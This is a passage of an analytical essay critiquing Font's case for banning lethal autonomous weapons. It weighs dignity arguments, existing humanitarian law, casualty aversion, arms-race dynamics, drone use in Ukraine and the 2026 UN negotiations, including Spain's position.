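In her reply, Font writes that humans are fallible and these machines are not, because people program them to carry out attacks. Six pages earlier, she says that error is intrinsic to the machines. Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, and the later one supports her opponents' case. She probably means two different things. A machine can mistake a shepherd for a fighter, but it cannot waver, disobey or regret what it did. By "fallible" she seems to mean the human capacity to depart from the mission, which she calls the essence of humanity.

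Font is consistent on that reading, but she still needs to explain why fallibility is a reason to give people the task. Airline passengers do not value a pilot's ability to make mistakes. The child benefits from the soldier's freedom not to shoot, and Font's argument would be clearer if she defended that freedom without praising fallibility in general.

Suppose, then, that soldiers clearing a town would kill ten bystanders and machines would kill four. Font's remaining objection is to letting a machine decide at all. Others call this the objection from dignity, which holds that a person should not die because a sensor reading matched a profile, without anyone having considered that this was a human life. Font speaks of "dehumanisation" and says that the weapons affect our sense of humanity, but she states the idea more than she argues for it.

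The article *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* offers a way to test the objection. It proposes that an attack in a just war shows basic respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants and minimises incidental harm to them. An autonomous weapon meets this standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would. The standard concerns only conduct, so the weapon need not understand anything. By this test, killing Font's armed child would be disrespectful only if a responsible soldier would have captured him instead. Font would presumably answer that the soldier's conduct matters because he had a choice and knew what he was choosing.

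Artillery is a problem for her answer. A shell cannot recognise a human being, and gunners who fire at a map reference many kilometres away do not consider any individual's life. If dignity requires that someone consider the particular victim, much of ordinary warfare violates it too. A defender of the objection can reply that the gunners at least decided to attack that place at that time, and that existing weapons may also be wrong. By that reasoning, autonomous weapons differ from artillery in degree.

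Philosophers disagree about how much remains. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics and concludes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support a ban. Simpson and Müller argue that killer robots can be permissible even under just war theory, in which a large benefit to some people does not automatically justify a wrong done to others.

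Font's case against delegation can hold even if a machine would save more lives than a person, but she doesn't discuss the deaths that would result from not using it. In the town, she would have to tell the families of six people that the army had a way to save their relatives and didn't use it, because a person had to make the decision. Some would accept that, much as people accept that the police may not torture a suspect even to save lives. But torture wrongs the suspect, and it is less clear that a combatant who may lawfully be killed suffers an additional wrong when software selects him.

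### Whether existing law is enough

Governments disagree about whether the present law of war already covers these weapons. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, Russia said that it did, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most participating governments said that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaigner Mary Wareham had said in August, in Radiocable's *La ONU urge regular las armas autónomas* (2026), that the laws were written for humans and not for machines.

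The existing rules can also be defended on the ground that they address humans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests how often language models in simulated conflicts choose actions that would endanger civilians. It does not describe the models as breaking the law, and quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli to explain why: "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". On this view, the duty of distinction belongs to the commander, so Font asks the wrong question when she asks whether an algorithm can respect it. The commander has to ask whether this weapon, in this valley, will attack shepherds, and if the commander cannot tell, the launch is already unlawful.

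*Law at the Speed of AI* adds that states must review every new weapon for legality before using it. Arkin relied on much the same rules when he wrote that existing law appeared, at first glance, to cover autonomous weapons adequately. In practice, each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. A treaty could set common tests and limit where and when armies may use autonomous weapons. This would make the existing duties easier to enforce without changing their purpose.

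The case of the child with a gun requires a different kind of rule, because a reviewer who followed existing law could approve a weapon that reliably recognised armed children taking part in combat and shot them. States that want a person to have the chance to spare the child would need a new law requiring it.

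## Wars without soldiers' coffins: easier wars, the arms race and the call for a ban

Even a weapon that obeyed every rule of war could make wars more common. In her Papeles article, Font reaches this conclusion in steps:

- Robots fight in place of soldiers, so fewer soldiers die.
- Politicians no longer have to face the return of soldiers' bodies or write letters of condolence to the families.
- Citizens object less to a war that kills none of their own people, and they tire of it less if it drags on.
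- Politicians under less pressure make less effort to find a solution without violence.
- Wars become easier to start.

Font adds that politicians increasingly ask their armed forces for interventions with "zero dead", and that this demand drives the development of the weapons. She hedges the intermediate steps of her argument, saying that politicians "can" resist war less, but states with certainty that wars "will be" easier to start.

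### The operator who goes home to dinner

Font describes a soldier who fights this kind of war in shifts, then goes home to have dinner and check his children's homework. She cites the American political scientist P. W. Singer's idea that physical distance from the weapon and its effects can also create psychological and moral distance and weaken the sense of responsibility.

Some of Font's own details suggest otherwise. In her 2020 article, she wrote that a Reaper drone's cameras can read a number plate from three kilometres away and that the pictures reach the operators in 1.2 seconds. Those operators may see far more of the people they kill than a bomber crew does. A 2013 study by the American military's health surveillance centre found that drone pilots, despite being thousands of kilometres away, had mental health problems at about the same rate as pilots who flew in combat.

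The soldier in the image is also operating or supervising a drone, but nobody supervises an autonomous weapon as Font defines it. All of her reasoning applies to piloted drones, which already keep soldiers out of danger and which her ban would not cover. Autonomy would mainly let an army use more drones at once. An army with 500 operators cannot closely control 5,000 drones, but it could launch 5,000 that choose their own targets. Autonomy would also remove the last person who watches the victims.

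### Whether soldiers' deaths restrain governments

There is good evidence that casualties reduce support for a war. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller compared American opinion polls with casualty figures from Korea and Vietnam. Support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold:

support ≈ a − 15 × log₁₀(casualties)

Here *a* is a constant for each war. On this pattern, a government loses as much support when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Early losses matter most, so a weapon that prevents them would remove much of the restraint. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler later qualified this in *Success Matters* (2005), arguing that Americans tolerated deaths in Iraq better when they expected to win.

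Governments have acted on such fears. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced within days that American troops would leave Somalia. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO's governments were far more willing to bomb than to send ground troops. NATO bombed for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, while Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians. Kosovo supports Font's claim that low risk makes force easier to use, though NATO kept its risk low with ordinary piloted aircraft.

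In their book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke used survey experiments to test how drones affect Americans' support for military operations. They varied the description of an operation and asked respondents whether they would support it. Drones affected support, but the effects were more nuanced than the critics' argument implies. The experiments measured what people said about imaginary operations, so they can't show that a government expecting public approval would stop negotiating. Font offers no evidence for that step either.

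The American drone campaign is closer to what she fears. *La amenaza de la proliferación de los drones (2)*, a report in the Spanish magazine La Marea, cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count for Pakistan, Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia, which found that American strikes killed at least 10,888 people between 2004 and 2018, including 910 to 2,200 civilians. The United States could keep this up for fourteen years partly because so few Americans died. But it's hard to know what would have happened without drones. In Afghanistan the United States already had an army on the ground, and in Yemen the alternative might have been commando raids, piloted bombers or nothing.

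Font's argument leaves out that soldiers' deaths can also push a country into war. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's war games, published as *Wargame of Drones* (2022), teams that lost a drone to enemy fire retaliated less than teams that lost a piloted aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Six months later a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the escalation that followed ended in the killing of Soleimani, which Font described at the start of her 2020 article. Unmanned weapons may therefore lead to more small attacks and fewer large reprisals, but nobody has measured which effect is greater.

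The people in all these cases had time to decide. Mary Wareham, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, told La Marea that the speed of autonomous weapons could make a conflict spiral out of control. In the same report, the philosopher Peter Asaro recalled that private talks between Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban missile crisis. If two swarms returned each other's fire within seconds, leaders would have no time to change their minds as Trump did.

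The war in Ukraine shows how much Font's argument depends on who is fighting. El Cronista's *La guerra con drones e IA ya empezó y nadie está listo* gives an estimate of more than four million Ukrainian drones for 2025 alone. Yet the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research centre, estimated in June 2025 that the war had killed up to 250,000 Russian soldiers and between 60,000 and 100,000 Ukrainians. When both sides have drones, they use them to kill each other's soldiers. Russia's losses did not make its government stop the war. Soldiers' deaths restrain politicians only where families and voters can punish them, so Font's argument fits a democracy attacking a much weaker enemy far better than it fits Russia.

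### Low-cost war and whose lives count

Font calls this "low cost" war in three senses: financial, because a drone costs much less than a fighter aircraft; political, because leaders avoid blame for dead soldiers; and ethical, because the attacking country sacrifices nobody. She asks whether soldiers' lives are then worth more than civilians', and whether some lives are expendable. She accuses the public, too, of double standards, because society demands military intervention but will not accept deaths of its own.

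Protecting soldiers does not by itself treat civilians as worth less. A commander who sends a robot instead of a platoon to search a house has not put the family inside at greater risk. Font's charge is fair when an army protects its soldiers by endangering civilians, for example by bombing the house so that nobody has to enter it. The test is whether the army would accept the same risk to its own citizens.

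Font also assumes that making wars easier is bad. That is true of most wars, but fear of casualties can also prevent a rescue. After losing soldiers in Somalia, the United States was unwilling to intervene in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. Someone who thinks it should have intervened has a reason to want weapons that make intervention politically easier. Font could reply that governments would use such weapons for their own interests far more often than for rescues.

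Font's 2022 article contains a better reason for worry, although she doesn't connect it with robots. She writes that the weaker side in a war usually tolerates losses better than Western countries do, and so tries to wear its opponent down. That strategy would be useless against an army of machines. The weaker side would still want to inflict pain, and with no soldiers within reach, it might attack the civilians of the country that sent the machines.

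### The arms race and European money

Font attributes the race to build these weapons mainly to economics. She told Xarxanet that whoever develops new prototypes with artificial intelligence "will have dominance over the economy" and will make other countries dependent. In her 2024 interview with Íñiguez de Heredia, she described the rivalry behind the race, in which the United States fears that China will overtake it in technology and restricts sales of advanced chips to slow China down. She mentioned the belief that the West has led the world since the Renaissance because it mastered technology, but said she did not know whether this was true or a myth.

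States build these weapons at least as much out of fear as for profit. La Marea reports that India says it is developing autonomous weapons to defend itself against China, with which it shares more than 3,300 kilometres of border. In August 2023 the American deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, also to counter China. Each government might prefer that nobody had the weapons but build them anyway because it can't be sure the others won't. A state that wants profit has to give something up to sign a treaty, while a frightened state may sign if inspectors can assure it that its rivals are complying. That assurance would be hard to provide because software is very difficult to inspect.

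Font was surprised that the European Union's budget had a chapter for defence for the first time, with one line to subsidise states' arms purchases and another to help companies develop military technology. Her description is accurate. The European Defence Fund has about 8 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, roughly a third for research and the rest for development. The sums have since grown. In 2025 the Union created a scheme of up to 150 billion euros in loans for arms purchases, and the European Commission proposed 131 billion for defence and space in the budget for 2028 to 2034.

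The fund is still small, at little more than a billion euros a year for 27 countries. By Font's figure, Spain's defence ministry alone had spent 33 billion by the end of 2025. The regulation that created the fund also excludes lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over strikes against people. Font does not mention this exclusion. It does not cover drones that can run with or without an operator, because they offer the possibility of control. In Brunet's terms, the fund can pay for constructive autonomy and leave autonomy of use to the buyer.

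### Who will get the weapons

Font says little about proliferation. She told Xarxanet that many countries do not develop this technology and never will, because they are "just buyers". She mentions private users in passing but does not predict that terrorists will get hold of autonomous weapons.

Others in the campaign warn about who could acquire these weapons and how they could be used. La Marea warns that falling production costs will create a market for terrorist groups, lone attackers and drug gangs, and points to Mexican gangs that already attack rivals with drones. According to El Cronista, the computer scientist Stuart Russell fears that software could select people to attack by their face or by a religious symbol. Asaro expects the weapons to spread to police forces and borders, and says in La Marea's *Una máquina no debería poder decidir si una persona vive o muere* (2024) that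 authoritarian governments will use them against their own populations.

If the weapons are cheap and easy to copy, Font is wrong to think that most countries will remain buyers. The evidence from Ukraine supports the campaign on this point. IIEc-UNAM describes entrepreneurs, engineers and military units there who build self-guiding drones from commercial parts, often with code found online. Some of the technology originally helped drones film surfers. The Mexican gangs' use of drones is weaker evidence, because a person can fly a drone into a rival's house without artificial intelligence.

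Because these weapons are easy to copy, poorer states can't count on only a few powers having them, which gives those states a stronger reason to want the ban Font calls for. But they could also build their own, and a government under threat may prefer that to a treaty its neighbour has not signed.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Font said she would "almost assure" the interviewer that autonomous armed drones had flown in Ukraine, and her remark had some support at the time. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Saker was describing its own product, and outsiders could not easily check the claim.

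The evidence from 2025 is firmer but concerns a lower level of autonomy. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), found that software for the last part of the flight had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The operator picks a vehicle, and the drone steers itself into it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Bondar did not find full autonomy on the battlefield. In Font's scheme, a person still performs both critical tasks.

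Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to make drones more autonomous, since a drone that needs no radio link can't lose it. In November 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Her phrase also covers software that only proposes targets, so it doesn't confirm that drones in Ukraine choose whom to kill. Font's guess remains plausible, at least for isolated attacks, but the public evidence doesn't justify her words "almost assure".

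### A ban without the states that own the weapons

Font expects the countries that produce autonomous weapons to oppose a ban. She relies on countries that do not make them, "not the poorest, but the intermediate ones", to press for one at the United Nations. Her model is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted for in July 2017 and which came into force in 2021. In her interview with Íñiguez de Heredia, she placed the same hope in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and spoke of a "revolt of the poor countries".

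The nuclear ban treaty shows that such states can write a treaty without the great powers, but it may change little. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it or dismantled a warhead because of it. A ban on autonomous weapons with the same membership would bind the countries least likely to build them.

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are more encouraging. In both cases, talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to produce a ban, so a group of governments negotiated a treaty elsewhere. The landmine treaty was concluded in 1997 and the cluster munition treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. Even so, members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the United States hardly used mines for decades, though it never joined. Some producers can also be persuaded to accept a ban, as Spain was. It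 had made cluster munitions before it signed the 2008 treaty, then gave up production and destroyed its stocks.

War has since weakened both treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in 2025, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A ban that relies mainly on shame is weakest when a government expects an invasion. The members still meet, and Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports a gathering on cluster munitions in Laos in autumn 2026.

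Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Campaigners against mines could also show the public thousands of people who had lost legs. Font told Xarxanet that until people are scandalised by something, "that thing doesn't exist". States did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The major powers accepted that ban, but few generals thought they needed such lasers to win a war.

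Some of Font's allies now ask for more than she did. In June 2026 Lafede.cat, a federation of Catalan organisations for global justice, joined an appeal by Access Now, Amnesty Tech and Human Rights Watch. The appeal, Lafede.cat's *Declaració contra l'ús de la IA en l'àmbit bèl·lic* (2026), urges states and companies to stop supplying AI for any step leading to a lethal military decision, including large language models and systems that generate targets. The demand would cover Lavender, which Font's definition leaves out, but it would require armies to give up tools they use every day.

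### The UN talks and Spain's position

The UN General Assembly passed a first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another in December 2024 by 166 to 3. In 2025 more than 150 states again voted in favour, but the United States joined Russia in voting against. The resolutions call for reports and consultations and are not binding, and a state can support more talks while opposing a ban.

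Formal talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. The convention's review conference in November 2026 began with broad support for negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening other delegations had proposed alternatives to every operative part of the proposal. In the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to these words, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

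According to JURIST, the result is a mandate for a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both can be right, since the experts can now draft a text, but Russia or the United States can still stop it from becoming law.

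Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push. Four of these are wealthy Western countries, so Font's statement to Xarxanet that "all Western ones" resist limits is too sweeping. Her expectation that the path would be "very long" has proved more accurate. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention, as governments did with mines and cluster munitions.

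Spain is not among those seven, though it has supported rules. In 2022 it signed a joint paper with France, Germany and four other European states proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. In March 2023 it joined the Latin American governments, Portugal and Andorra at the Ibero-American summit in calling for a legally binding instrument. The 2022 proposal is weaker than Font's demand, because a government could argue that a weapon is not "completely" outside human control if an officer chose the area and switched it on. Still, the Spanish ambassador, with whom the Centre Delàs tries to keep in touch, already accepts part of its case. If some states leave Geneva to write their own treaty, Spain will have to choose between joining them without the United States, as it did for mines and cluster munitions, and staying out, as it has with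 the nuclear ban.
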